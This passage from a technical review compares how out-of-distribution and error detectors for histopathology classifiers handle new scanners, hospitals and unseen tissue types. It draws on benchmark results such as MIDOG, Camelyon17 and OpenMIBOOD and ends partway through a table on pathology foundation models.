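Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to separate in-distribution images from covariate-shifted ones. Medical training data are scarce, and privacy rules often prevent access to them, so developers may be unable to make a classifier robust to every scanner. Detecting a new scanner may then be more useful than trying again to make the classifier robust. In their test on dividing cells, a detector should therefore flag images that differ from the training images mainly in the scanner used. One setting in OpenOOD v1.5 instead merges such images with the in-distribution ones, so a detector loses points for flagging them.

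The best argument for flagging every slide from a new hospital is that nobody knows a classifier's accuracy there until someone has labelled slides from that hospital. Results from the Camelyon17-WILDS networks showed that good accuracy at other hospitals does not guarantee it at a new one. A detector that only recognises slides from new hospitals does not need to predict which of the classifier's labels are correct.

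Detectors that flag every slide from a new hospital are also easier to test. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that images are usually divided into ID and OOD in the same way for every network, so AUROC can be compared between networks. This holds for hospitals, since a slide's hospital is the same whichever network reads it. The test needs only a record of where each slide came from, not a pathologist's outlines of the tumors.

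Flagging every slide from a new hospital does not account for improvements in the classifier. If developers retrained the network until it classified all of those slides correctly, a perfect shift detector would still send every one to a pathologist.

### Flag only the mistakes

Oh and colleagues consider that drawback decisive. They argue that flagging all covariate shift conflicts with developers' goal of generalisation, the ability to work on images unlike the training set. In their view, a detector should flag a shifted image only if the classifier gets it wrong. They call this an emerging consensus in machine learning, although Gutbrod and colleagues took the opposite position a year later.

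*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) gives this aim a formal definition. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for image x, and Ω(x) the correct label. The scope of the classifier is the set of images it labels correctly:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect monitor accepts every image in D_f, the set of images that the network f classifies correctly, and flags all others, whichever hospital they come from. It therefore flags a confident mistake on a slide from a training hospital and accepts a correctly classified slide from a new one. Because D_f depends on the network, retraining changes which slides need a flag.

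With two classes, a perfect monitor would amount to a perfect classifier, because software could correct every label it flagged as wrong by swapping "normal" and "tumour". Near-perfect error detection is therefore unrealistic when the classification task is itself hard. A more realistic aim is to rank labels so that the wrong ones tend to come first.

Most such rankings rely on the classifier's confidence, but the same confidence may correspond to a different accuracy at a new hospital. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, trained simple classifiers on the features of eight pretrained networks, seven of them built for pathology. Koyun tested them on 20 pairs of training and test hospitals from Camelyon17, and on four pairs of datasets that also differed in tissue and in what counted as positive. The study measured calibration, or how closely confidence matches accuracy. When the classifier's AUROC on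 the new data was below about 0.85, training on more labels from the original source worsened calibration on the new data in 86–88% of cases. Above 0.85, this happened in only 1–8% of cases.

The harmful cases came mainly from pairings that changed the task, and more labels generally helped between Camelyon17 hospitals. This pattern is still a problem for error detection, because confidence seems least trustworthy where the classifier transfers worst and makes the most mistakes. Adjusting the temperature on the original data did harm when transfer failed. In a two-class task, temperature cannot change how patches rank by confidence, but it does change which ones pass a fixed confidence threshold.

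Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*. They combined five foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on very many slides. They trained a small slide classifier on top of each model, penalizing each classifier for disagreeing with the others. The entropy of the averaged prediction identified unreliable slides better than standard methods did, including when they trained on one Camelyon collection and tested on the other. The two collections share two hospitals, so this cross-collection test is only partly a test of new hospitals.

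### Ignore the hospital and react to the tissue

A third group of researchers wants the detector to ignore stain and scanner and flag only unusual tissue. Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, study anomaly detection, in which a detector learns from normal examples alone. They treat an image as a combination of content, which makes it normal or abnormal, and style, which depends on the hospital. The detector's features should keep the content and drop the style.

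They illustrate this with objects described by three numbers. An object is normal if its first two numbers are equal, and the third records the environment, such as the hospital. A detector that uses only the first number is unaffected by the hospital but cannot detect when the first two differ. One that uses all three can detect abnormal objects but also flags normal ones from a new hospital. The right choice is to use the first two, which show whether an object is normal and leave out the hospital.

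Real images don't come with a separate number for the hospital, so Carvalho and colleagues add a penalty during training:

Ω = sum over pairs of hospitals (e, e′) of MMD(features of normal tissue from e, features of normal tissue from e′)

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) estimates how far apart two sets of features are, and it is zero when their distributions match. If an MMD penalty is weighted too heavily, the network could reduce it to zero by giving every patch identical features, which would then no longer distinguish tumour from normal tissue or one hospital from another.

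In the Camelyon17 test, detectors trained on normal lymph node tissue from two or three hospitals had to find tumour at the others. Carvalho and colleagues added the penalty to six existing methods, and AUROC at the unseen hospitals rose by 2–8%. Two of the methods then did almost as well there as at the training hospitals. The penalty requires a record of which hospital each training slide came from. It also aligns only normal tissue, so abnormal tissue could still look different between hospitals. The test treated tumour as the anomaly, but for a classifier already trained to recognise tumour, the anomaly would have to be something else, such as a lymphoma.

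In *SOoD*, Bozorgtabar, Vray and colleagues come closer to that situation. They used two collections of colorectal patches that share seven tissue types. The second also contains an eighth type, complex stroma, which served as the unseen class. A separate network redrew patches from the first collection in the style of the second, and the detector learned to group each patch with its redrawn version. They then fine-tuned the detector on unlabelled patches from the second collection. Its AUROC for complex stroma was 0.928, compared with 0.526 to 0.896 for five other methods trained on both collections. Without the fine-tuning it was 0.884, slightly below the best of those five.

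The fine-tuning patches did not include any complex stroma, so somebody must already have known which patches to leave out, which a laboratory with unlabelled slides wouldn't know. The AUROC also doesn't show that the detector ignores the source of an image. All the test patches came from the second collection, so a detector that added the same amount to each of their scores would have the same AUROC. A direct test would compare ordinary tissue from the two collections, and an AUROC near 0.5 would be a success.

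### An external hospital where accuracy held

Thagaard and colleagues tested a classifier on real slides from hospitals that were not in its training data, and their results offer some support for each answer. They trained their networks to find breast cancer metastases, using 372 slides from six hospitals. One test set came from hospitals that also supplied training slides, and another came from a new hospital. A third set, from a different new hospital, contained lymph nodes with colon cancer metastases.

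They also used AUROC to measure how well confidence distinguished wrong predictions from correct ones. This AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct one.

| Test slides | Accuracy, single network | AUROC for errors, single network | AUROC for errors, ensemble of five | AUROC for errors, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals used in training (129 slides) | 90.5% | 0.826 | 0.839 | 0.791 |
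| New hospital (135 slides) | 94.3% | 0.777 | 0.823 | 0.809 |
| Colon cancer, another new hospital (81 slides) | 79.0% | 0.767 | 0.786 | 0.715 |

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. A patch made of 70% tumour image and 30% normal image gets the label "70% tumour", which discourages extreme confidence.

Accuracy was higher at the new hospital than at the familiar ones. A perfect shift detector would have flagged all 135 slides there, although about 94% of the patch labels were right. This result supports Oh and colleagues, but it comes from one hospital. The networks of Koh and colleagues averaged 70.3% at their new hospital, and a laboratory cannot tell from an unlabelled slide which of the two cases it is in. Training on six hospitals instead of three and using larger patches probably helped.

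The results for detecting errors are worse. When a wrong label was compared with a correct one, a single network scored the wrong label as more reliable about a fifth of the time. Thagaard and colleagues judged none of their methods good enough to detect errors.

For the unseen squamous cell carcinoma, the false positive rate at 95% recall was 97.6% for the single network, 92.6% for the ensemble and 47.5% for mixup. Thagaard and colleagues do not say which images are the positives. Their areas under the precision-recall curve fell sharply when they kept only a few of the carcinoma slides, which is consistent with the OOD images being the positives. If the OOD images are also the positives for the false positive rate, the single network would flag 97.6% of the familiar patches to catch 95% of the carcinoma patches, which is slightly worse than flagging at random.

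Mixup looks far better, but it may have reacted partly to the hospital, or to tumour in general, and not just to the cancer type. The "familiar" patches came from one new hospital and included normal tissue, while the OOD patches came from another and contained only carcinoma. Mixup was also the least accurate method at the training hospitals, at 86.5%, and the worst there at finding errors.

Whether the missed carcinomas count as failures depends on what the detector is for. The single network sorted 89.3% of the patches from these slides correctly into tumour and normal, so a detector meant to flag only mistakes should let most of them pass. But if the treatment depends on the type of cancer, the label "tumour" is not enough, and the pathologist needed a warning. Thagaard and colleagues consider such algorithms ready for clinical use on the organ and disease in the training set, but warn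 users not to expect an alarm for new abnormalities.

### Why error-detection scores are hard to compare

In the table above, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.3% at the new hospital, while the AUROC for errors fell from 0.826 to 0.777. This drop does not show that the network's confidence became less useful there. Ashukha and colleagues explain that each network makes different mistakes, so the AUROC for errors measures performance on a different task for each network, even on identical images.

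Suppose network A mislabels 20 of 100 patches. Ten of those mistakes have lower confidence than any correct label, and the other ten are scattered evenly among the correct labels, so its AUROC for detecting mistakes is 0.75. Network B labels the ten low-confidence patches correctly but still mislabels the other ten, which are again scattered evenly, so its AUROC is 0.5. B is still the better network to use, because if a pathologist corrects any mistakes among the ten least confident labels from each network, A has ten mistakes left and B has about nine.

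Oh and colleagues criticise earlier work, including that of Thagaard and colleagues, for using AUROC and AUPR in this way. They use the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) instead, which *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) describes. It imagines an expert who corrects the classifier's labels one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the share of errors left against the share of labels checked. Random checking gives a straight line down to zero. A perfect ranking puts all the errors first, so its curve falls as steeply as possible. The ratio compares two areas:

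PRR = (area between the random line and the detector's curve) / (area between the random line and the perfect curve)

A PRR of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. A negative value means the classifier tends to be more uncertain when it is right than when it is wrong.

Take ten patches with two errors, which rank first and fourth by uncertainty. Two errors remain before any checking, one after the first check, and none after the fourth. The area under this curve is 4, in units of errors times patches. It would be 10 for random checking and 2 for a perfect ranking, so:

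PRR = (10 − 4) / (10 − 2) = 0.75

The AUROC for the same ranking is 0.875, because 14 of the 16 pairs of an error and a correct label are in the right order. The two numbers are closely related. Every pair in the wrong order adds exactly one unit to the area under the curve. A perfect ranking has no such pairs, and random checking gets half of them wrong on average. It follows that:

PRR = 2 × AUROC − 1

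PRR is therefore AUROC on a different scale, and it cannot remove the problem that Ashukha and colleagues describe. Network A has a PRR of 0.5 and network B has a PRR of 0, although B is better. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* is right to recommend PRR over AUPR, because the AUPR of a random ranking rises with the error rate. The objection to AUROC doesn't hold in the same way. PRR and AUROC are both fine for comparing detectors on one network, where the set of errors is fixed. To compare networks, a clinic would learn more from the number of errors left after a pathologist has checked, say, 10% of the labels.

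### Unseen classes and errors favour different detectors

Oh and colleagues tested the same detectors on both aims, using BreakHis, which has images of eight types of breast tumour, and NCT-CRC, which has patches of nine types of colorectal tissue. For unseen classes, they left two BreakHis types or three NCT-CRC types out of training at a time, until each type had been left out once, and tested whether the detectors recognised the missing types. Because the unseen and familiar images come from the same collection, this test isolates semantic shift better than comparing organs does. Some classes, such as fat or empty background, are still easy to detect, while others are hard, such as muscle when the training data include the similar-looking connective tissue around tumours.

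To test how well the detectors caught errors, they used software to simulate blur, colour changes, digitisation faults and artefacts in the ordinary test images, all at moderate severity. They then measured how well each detector separated the altered images that the classifier got wrong from those it got right.

The table below covers two networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), which splits an image into squares and learns how they relate. The networks were pretrained on either everyday photographs (ImageNet) or 19 million H&E patches, using one of two methods, SwAV or MoCo v2. The figures are AUROC for unseen classes and PRR for errors, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

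| Network, pretraining and dataset | Target | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | k-nearest neighbours | ViM | Entropy of a four-network ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet, BreakHis | Unseen classes | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.722 | 0.790 | 0.751 |
| | Errors | 0.418 | 0.182 | 0.225 | 0.215 | 0.451 |
| ResNet-50, SwAV, NCT-CRC | Unseen classes | 0.809 | 0.875 | 0.870 | 0.886 | 0.844 |
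| | Errors | 0.617 | 0.516 | 0.607 | 0.532 | 0.626 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2, BreakHis | Unseen classes | 0.722 | 0.825 | 0.746 | 0.819 | 0.773 |
| | Errors | 0.211 | 0.333 | 0.224 | 0.344 | 0.254 |
| ViT, ImageNet, NCT-CRC | Unseen classes | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.907 |
| | Errors | 0.751 | 0.464 | 0.575 | 0.516 | 0.749 |

The ViT on BreakHis shows the usual pattern most clearly. Feature distances are best at detecting unseen classes, but softmax confidence is about twice as good as any of them at detecting errors. This makes sense because an unseen tumour type can change features that the final layer doesn't use, while errors on altered images are more likely to lie near the boundary between two known classes, where confidence is low.

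The last two settings don't follow this pattern. With MoCo v2 on BreakHis, the Mahalanobis distance and ViM beat softmax confidence at finding errors too. ViM also beat it with the other two ResNet-50 networks pretrained on H&E patches. For the ViT on NCT-CRC, the ensemble's entropy, which uses only output probabilities, was best at recognising unseen classes. Oh and colleagues conclude that no detector is best in every setting. They suggest starting with ViM and softmax confidence side by side, which takes little compute and did about as well as the ensemble.

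Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give a general reason for the split in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Uncertainty-based scores flag images with uncertain predictions, and feature-based scores flag images whose features are far from those of the training images, but neither property is the same as being out-of-distribution. For example, a borderline lesion from a training hospital is familiar but gets an uncertain prediction, while a clear metastasis from a new scanner may have distant features and still get the right label. Li and colleagues find that larger models, more data and combinations of the two kinds of score don't remove the mismatch.

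The error results of Oh and colleagues are also weak evidence about real hospitals. Blurring a patch leaves its patient, section thickness and dyes unchanged, whereas a new hospital changes all three at once and usually alters the image less. The alterations were severe for some networks, cutting accuracy on BreakHis from 95% to 58% for the ResNet-50 with MoCo v2 and from 95% to 67% for the ViT. An error detector that works well when mistakes are this common may do worse at a hospital where they are few and subtle, as happened with the single network of Thagaard and colleagues.

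### A new scanner on which the classifier stays 95% accurate

Suppose a laboratory reads 500 slides a day and replaces its scanner. The classifier is still 95% accurate, so it mislabels 25 slides a day, but nobody in the laboratory knows yet that its accuracy hasn't changed. The table shows what a perfect detector of each kind would do in this case, and what it would do if accuracy had fallen to 70%. In both cases, we assume that pathologists correct every flagged slide and that no slide contains an unfamiliar kind of tissue.

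| Perfect detector of | Flags at 95% accuracy | Errors left | Flags at 70% accuracy | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scanners and hospitals | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Errors | 25 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar tissue | 0 | 25 | 0 | 150 |

If the laboratory reads every flagged slide by hand, the shift detector makes the software useless. But 500 flags in one day can all have the same cause, a new scanner, and pathologists could check the classifier by labeling 200 of that scanner's slides. If the classifier got 190 of them right, its accuracy on the new scanner would probably be between 91% and 97%. The laboratory could then accept the scanner and add its slides to the detector's reference set. This check takes less than a day of extra reading, and the flags would have prompted the same check if accuracy had been 70%.

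Nobody has a perfect error detector, but an imperfect one could still help. Suppose a classifier mislabels 25 of 500 slides, and the detector has the AUROC of 0.777 that Thagaard and colleagues measured for patches at their new hospital. Suppose also that the scores of correct and wrong labels follow normal distributions with equal spread. If pathologists read the 50 most suspicious slides, they would find about 10 of the errors. Correcting those would raise accuracy from 95% to 97%, which may well be worth the extra reading. But the laboratory could not tell from the flags alone whether the classifier was safe on the new scanner, because the number of flags might hardly change even if accuracy fell to 70% through mistakes made with high confidence.

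If the classifier is 95% accurate on slides from the new scanner, the tissue detector does no new harm, since the laboratory also had 25 errors a day with the old scanner. The detector would still flag a lymphoma without hiding it among 499 other flags. Neither scanner warnings nor a confidence score can be relied on to do that. But leaving the scanner change unflagged is justified only if the change doesn't affect the classifier. A detector with its own features, trained to disregard stain, could miss the change while a classifier that relies on stain mislabels 150 slides a day.

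## Which detectors notice an unseen scanner or hospital?

Few of the common detectors can detect a new scanner. The best evidence comes from the histology part of OpenMIBOOD, a benchmark by Gutbrod and colleagues, because some of its test images differ from the training images in little except the scanner. Of the 24 post-hoc detectors they tested, one had an AUROC of 0.992 on the new scanners, and the next best had 0.603.

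### The MIDOG images

The images come from MIDOG, a collection of 503 H&E slides made for a competition in detecting dividing cells. Annotators drew boxes of 50 by 50 pixels around dividing cells and "imposters", which look like dividing cells but aren't. Gutbrod and colleagues cut out these boxes. To get a third class, they moved each box 100 pixels to the right and kept the new crop if it did not overlap an annotation. Their classifier, a ResNet-50, sorts the crops into dividing cells, imposters and other tissue.

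The collection has ten parts, called domains. The training crops come from 40 slides of breast cancer in domain 1a, and the other nine domains each change something:

- Domains 1b and 1c also show breast cancer, but other scanners digitised the slides.
- Domains 5 and 7 show other tumour types, from the same institution, with the same scanner and staining protocol as the training slides.
- Domains 2, 3, 4, 6a and 6b show other tumour types, some of them from dogs, and also differ in scanner or staining.

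Two outside datasets differ from PatchCamelyon in nearly every way. One contains silver-stained cervical cells, and the other contains breast cells collected by needle and treated with Papanicolaou stain.

Each scanner in domains 1a to 1c digitised a different set of slides. The patients therefore differ too, and the staining batches may as well, so "scanner shift" is a slight simplification.

### What happens on a new scanner

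The false positive rates below come from the appendix to Gutbrod and colleagues' paper. OOD crops are the positives, so each rate is the share of familiar crops wrongly flagged as OOD.

| Detector | AUROC, average | AUROC, 1b | FPR95, 1b | AUROC, 1c | FPR95, 1c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer Mahalanobis | 0.992 | 0.986 | 3.6% | 0.998 | 0.8% |
| Residual | 0.603 | 0.579 | 91.2% | 0.627 | 86.5% |
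| ViM | 0.597 | 0.590 | 89.6% | 0.605 | 85.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 0.586 | 0.569 | 89.2% | 0.603 | 86.9% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.580 | 0.567 | 86.1% | 0.592 | 90.0% |
| Softmax confidence | 0.534 | 0.517 | 94.0% | 0.550 | 93.6% |

Flagging at random would give a rate of 95%, so softmax confidence is close to useless here. The order of the four detectors above it means little, because with 251 familiar test crops from five slides, an AUROC in this range has a standard error of about 0.018 even if every crop is independent. The top detector's lead is far too large to be explained by this sampling error.

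A detector that only weakly separates single crops could still separate slides well if its scores are averaged over each slide. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.60 means that crops from the new scanner score about 0.36 standard deviations higher on average. Averaging 25 independent crops per slide would then raise the AUROC to about 0.90. But crops from one slide share a patient and a staining batch, so their scores tend to be high or low together. If this shared variation made up half of the variance, averaging would raise the AUROC only to about 0.64. The benchmark scores crops one at a time, so its results don't show which figure is more realistic.

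### Why the multi-layer detector wins

The winner, from Lee and colleagues, uses early layers as well as late ones. Comparing it with the last-layer version on the remaining domains shows what it responds to. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95 with OOD crops as the positives:

| Domain | What differs from the training crops | Multi-layer Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
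| 2 | Tumour type, and scanner or staining | 0.996 / 1.2% | 0.689 / 78.5% |
| 3 | Tumour type, and scanner or staining | 0.997 / 1.2% | 0.682 / 78.5% |
| 4 | Tumour type, and scanner or staining | 0.997 / 1.2% | 0.656 / 79.7% |
| 6a | Tumour type, species, scanner and institution | 0.990 / 2.0% | 0.626 / 84.1% |
| 6b | Tumour type, and scanner or staining | 0.997 / 1.2% | 0.610 / 86.9% |
| 5 | Tumour type only | 0.715 / 84.1% | 0.637 / 86.9% |
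| 7 | Tumour type only | 0.738 / 86.9% | 0.525 / 92.8% |

The multi-layer detector does badly only on domains 5 and 7, the only two that share a scanner and institution with the training slides. It still beats every other detector on both, though its tuning images included slides of those tumour types. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that its high scores depend heavily on covariate shift. This dependence is an advantage for a laboratory worried about unfamiliar scanners, but the benchmark average of 0.918 over domains 2 to 7 greatly overstates how well the detector would flag unfamiliar tumours on a laboratory's usual scanner.

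Data augmentation may also have put the last layer at a disadvantage. Gutbrod and colleagues trained with TrivialAugment, which randomly changes properties of the crops such as brightness, contrast and colour. This probably left less information about the scanner in the final features.

The training set is also small for the method. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses the same images and reports 1,896 training crops. Once the three class averages are subtracted, the crops can vary in at most 1,893 directions, so at least 155 of the last layer's 2,048 directions appear to have no variance. The covariance matrix then has no inverse, and the software has to use an approximation. The first block of a ResNet-50 outputs only 256 features, for which this many crops is plenty. Some of the advantage of early layers could therefore come from better covariance estimates rather than from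 colour and texture.

### Would it notice a scanner absent from tuning?

The multi-layer detector's layer weights depend on the OOD images used to fit them. Gutbrod and colleagues say they tuned all their detectors on validation slides from domains 2 to 7. By their list, there are 32 such slides, and 23 of them come from domains with a different scanner or staining. A regression fitted to these slides probably favours the layers where such differences show. The search also set the detector's optional pixel shift to zero, so the shift did not contribute to the result.

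If the description is complete, the detector learned its weights without any crops from 1b or 1c and still recognised both. That is encouraging, but MIDOG reuses scanners across tumour types, as domains 5 and 7 show, so some of the tuning slides could have come from the scanner used for 1b or 1c.

The same detector did much worse on the benchmark's surgical videos when the appearance changed in a way its tuning images didn't cover. Those images showed different instruments and operations, while the test included frames with smoke. Its AUROC was 0.457 on medium smoke, slightly worse than chance, but 0.844 on heavy smoke. The comparison with scanners isn't exact, because a scanner affects every pixel and smoke often covers only part of a frame.

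In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) fitted the layer weights on one OOD dataset at a time and tested them on all the others. The fitted weights favoured early layers for MIDOG, middle layers for the surgical videos and late layers for ImageNet photographs. They differed even between two sets of unfamiliar photographs.

They propose a detector that uses several layers but needs no OOD images. (They call it PRISM, but it has nothing to do with Koyun's study of calibration.) It works as follows:

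1. Average each feature over the whole image, at several depths of the network.
2. Scale each layer's list of averages to length 1, so that no layer dominates, and join the lists into one.
3. Find the 512 directions in which the joined lists of the training images vary most.
4. Compute the Mahalanobis distance within those directions, and the squared length of whatever lies outside them.
5. Multiply the two numbers to get the unfamiliarity score.

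On MIDOG, this detector had an average AUROC of 0.920, compared with 0.781 for the last-layer Mahalanobis detector and 0.969 for the tuned multi-layer one. It therefore achieved roughly three quarters of the tuned detector's improvement over the last-layer one without using any OOD images, although its formula is also different. These averages mix changes of tissue, stain and scanner, so they do not show how it would do on 1b and 1c alone.

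A multi-layer detector would thus probably detect a scanner that differs from the training scanner as much as those in MIDOG do. But weights fitted to such large differences could work poorly on a scanner whose images look more like the training images.

Late features can also work when they come from a network not trained on the task. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, took three general-purpose models trained to match pictures with text and measured the Mahalanobis distance in their final features. The average AUROC on domains 2 to 7 was between 0.808 and 0.881, compared with 0.632 for the same formula on the last layer of the benchmark's own classifier. The three models have at most 768 features, so 1,896 crops are enough to estimate the covariance. Discarding the directions with the least variance, where division by tiny numbers magnifies noise, added at most 0.01. Bolluyt and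 Comaniciu left out 1b and 1c, so they did not test a change of scanner alone.

### Training a network to pick out one image

The detectors so far compare a new image with a summary of the training data, or with stored features. Wagner and colleagues compare it with the training images themselves, even though these stay with the developer and the new image stays at the hospital. Their idea is that an unfamiliar image should be easy to tell apart from the training images. They train a network to do exactly that, for one new image at a time, and count how long it takes:

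1. The developer copies the classifier, gives the copy a new output that separates "new image" from "training image", and sends it to the hospital.
2. The hospital trains the copy briefly on its one image, while the developer trains another copy on the training images.
3. The hospital returns its weights, and the developer averages the two sets, giving its own a share α of 0.8.
4. Both sides repeat the process until the averaged network has recognised the new image five times running and labels at least 85% of the training images correctly.

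Fewer rounds indicate a more unfamiliar image. The best-performing version uses only training images of the class that the classifier predicts for the new image, since an ordinary dividing cell should be hardest to tell apart from other dividing cells.

Averaging weights may sound like a crude substitute for pooling the images, but in one case it is exactly equivalent. Let θ be the shared weights, η the size of a training step, and g_train and g_new the gradients each side computes. If each side takes one step:

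α(θ − η g_train) + (1 − α)(θ − η g_new) = θ − η[α g_train + (1 − α) g_new]

The right-hand side is one step on a pooled batch that contains several copies of the new image. With α = 0.8 and 16 training images per batch, it would contain four copies. In practice each side takes many steps per round to reduce communication, so the match is only approximate.

On MIDOG, Wagner and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.690 for their method over domains 2 to 7. The best of their seven comparison methods, which shapes the features during training, had 0.645, and ViM had 0.641. Their method averaged 0.724 over the five domains with a new scanner or stain, but 0.604 over domains 5 and 7. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector shows the same pattern with much higher AUROCs. It had 0.918 on the same domains, with a larger network and with OOD images for tuning, but Wagner and colleagues did not include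 it in their comparison. They also did not test domains 1b or 1c.

Wagner and colleagues use instance normalisation, which rescales each feature map within each image, because the hospital has only one image to train on. This also removes some of the overall difference in brightness and contrast that a new scanner would introduce, which may make the method worse at detecting one.

The method takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes per image. Even at 40 seconds each, the 5,000 patches of one slide would take more than two days, so a laboratory could check only a small sample. Every check also requires the developer's computer, and weights trained on a single patient's image leave the hospital, which a privacy officer might reasonably question.

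### Holding out a Camelyon17 hospital

A new hospital changes more than the scanner. *Know Your Space* (Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues, 2022) trained on patches from four of the five Camelyon17 hospitals and used the fifth as the OOD data. This test is closer to the clinical question than any published test on PatchCamelyon because the organ, the dyes and the task stayed the same.

Their detector is energy, but they change how the classifier trains so that energy becomes more informative. They create artificial unfamiliar images by distorting a training patch heavily and shuffling sixteen pieces of it, or by applying large random filters that alter its colours and textures. They also create artificial familiar examples, which are lists of features drawn from the outer edge of each class. Training then adds two penalties:

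penalty for familiar examples = max(0, E + 20)²

penalty for unfamiliar images = max(0, −7 − E)²

The first pushes the energy E of familiar examples below −20, and the second pushes the energy of unfamiliar images above −7. Narayanaswamy and colleagues chose these limits using only classification accuracy on skin images, so they needed no patches from the fifth hospital.

The study reports an improvement of about 7 to 35% in AUROC over five other methods, but shows the scores only in a bar chart. The gain alone doesn't show how good the detector is, since an increase from 0.45 to 0.80 would also fall in that range. The fifth hospital is also an easy test, because Koh and colleagues had picked it for looking the most distinctive. None of the five other methods measures distance from the training features, so the study can't show whether retraining beats a simple Mahalanobis detector. The random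 filters may also have helped by exposing the network to something like a change of stain during training.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues tested the same methods on a classifier of colorectal tissue, and this time listed the AUROCs. Of the methods in the table, VOS trains on artificial unfamiliar features and NDA on artificial unfamiliar images.

| Unfamiliar images | Generalized ODIN | VOS | NDA | Know Your Space |
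|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.960 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Photographs of skin lesions | 0.790 | 0.656 | 0.987 | 0.999 |
| Lymph node patches from Camelyon17 | 0.438 | 0.960 | 0.427 | 0.925 |
| Colorectal tissue types left out of training | 0.416 | 0.842 | 0.794 | 0.941 |

NDA detected chest X-rays almost perfectly but did worse than chance on lymph node patches. A developer who used X-rays and skin photographs to choose between VOS and NDA would have picked the wrong one for histology. The lymph node patches differ from the colorectal ones in both organ and laboratory, so even the lymph node result does not isolate the effect of a new hospital.

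### Which rankings carry over?

Gutbrod and colleagues ran the same 24 detectors on brain scans and on ImageNet photographs, so the results can be compared directly. The table lists AUROCs and also includes energy and SCALE, a variant of energy that first amplifies the late features.

| Detector | Histology, new scanner (1b, 1c) | Histology, new tumour on the same scanner (5, 7) | Brain MRI, new scanner | Photographs, new objects | Photographs, new or altered pictures of known objects |
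|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer Mahalanobis | 0.992 | 0.726 | 1.000 | 0.545 | 0.676 |
| Residual | 0.603 | 0.597 | 0.939 | 0.484 | 0.610 |
| ViM | 0.597 | 0.563 | 0.976 | 0.721 | 0.764 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 0.586 | 0.581 | 0.926 | 0.554 | 0.641 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.580 | 0.569 | 0.976 | 0.711 | 0.760 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.534 | 0.569 | 0.545 | 0.760 | 0.720 |
| Energy | 0.545 | 0.579 | 0.479 | 0.764 | 0.755 |
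| SCALE | 0.534 | 0.572 | 0.691 | 0.814 | 0.754 |

The multi-layer detector performed best on both new scanners, while softmax confidence and energy were close to chance on both. The detectors that use late features detected the new brain scanner well but hardly detected the new histology scanners. Nobody has shown why, but the brain scanner may have been an unusually easy case because it stored its images in a different orientation from the others. The researchers realigned the images, but a trace of the difference could remain.

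The ranking is nearly reversed on photographs of new objects, where SCALE leads and the multi-layer detector is second from last. The multi-layer detector also trails on altered pictures of known objects, the closest equivalent in photography to a new scanner. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that pixel brightness varies less in their medical images than in ImageNet. If ordinary photographs already differ widely in light and colour, a further change of the same kind will not stand out in the early layers. Slides from one laboratory are much more alike, so such a change is easier to detect there.

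On photographs, distances between features can outperform scores from the classifier's output, contrary to the usual summary that output scores work best on photographs and feature distances on medical images. Using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Krumpl and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.898 for the last-layer Mahalanobis distance and 0.417 for energy, an output score. Gutbrod and colleagues, who also used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, report 0.764 for energy on new objects and 0.896 on less similar pictures. Different test images cannot explain the gap between the two groups' energy results, because adding a third set of images with an AUROC of zero to Gutbrod's two would still leave an average of 0.55. The two networks were probably trained differently, which would mean that the ranking of methods depends on the particular network as much as on the kind of image.

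In both studies, the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector performed poorly on ImageNet and best on MIDOG. It was the only one of the 24 that reliably detected a new slide scanner, so a developer who chose a detector by its ImageNet score would have rejected it.

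## Do pathology foundation models make unfamiliar slides easier to detect?

The classifier in the MIDOG test had lost most traces of the scanner by its last layer, perhaps because its training did not reward keeping them. Pathology foundation models instead learn during pretraining, mostly without diagnostic labels, to represent whatever makes images alike or different. Developers then train a small classifier on the model's features, leaving the model itself unchanged. Stain and scanner also make images differ, so the features may well keep the information a detector needs to recognize slides from new hospitals.

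### What the features reveal about a slide's origin

To measure this, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), covering five cancer types and five medical centres. Each cancer came from at least three of the centres. They ran the patches through ten foundation models and trained simple classifiers on the features, once to predict the centre and once to predict the cancer type. Five of the models show the pattern:

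| Model | Accuracy for medical centre | Accuracy for cancer type | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 99.3% | 83.0% | 0.74 |
| Phikon | 98.7% | 82.9% | 0.84 |
| UNI | 95.6% | 71.3% | 0.88 |
| UNI2-h | 96.0% | 75.4% | 0.93 |
| Virchow2 | 95.7% | 78.6% | 1.2 |

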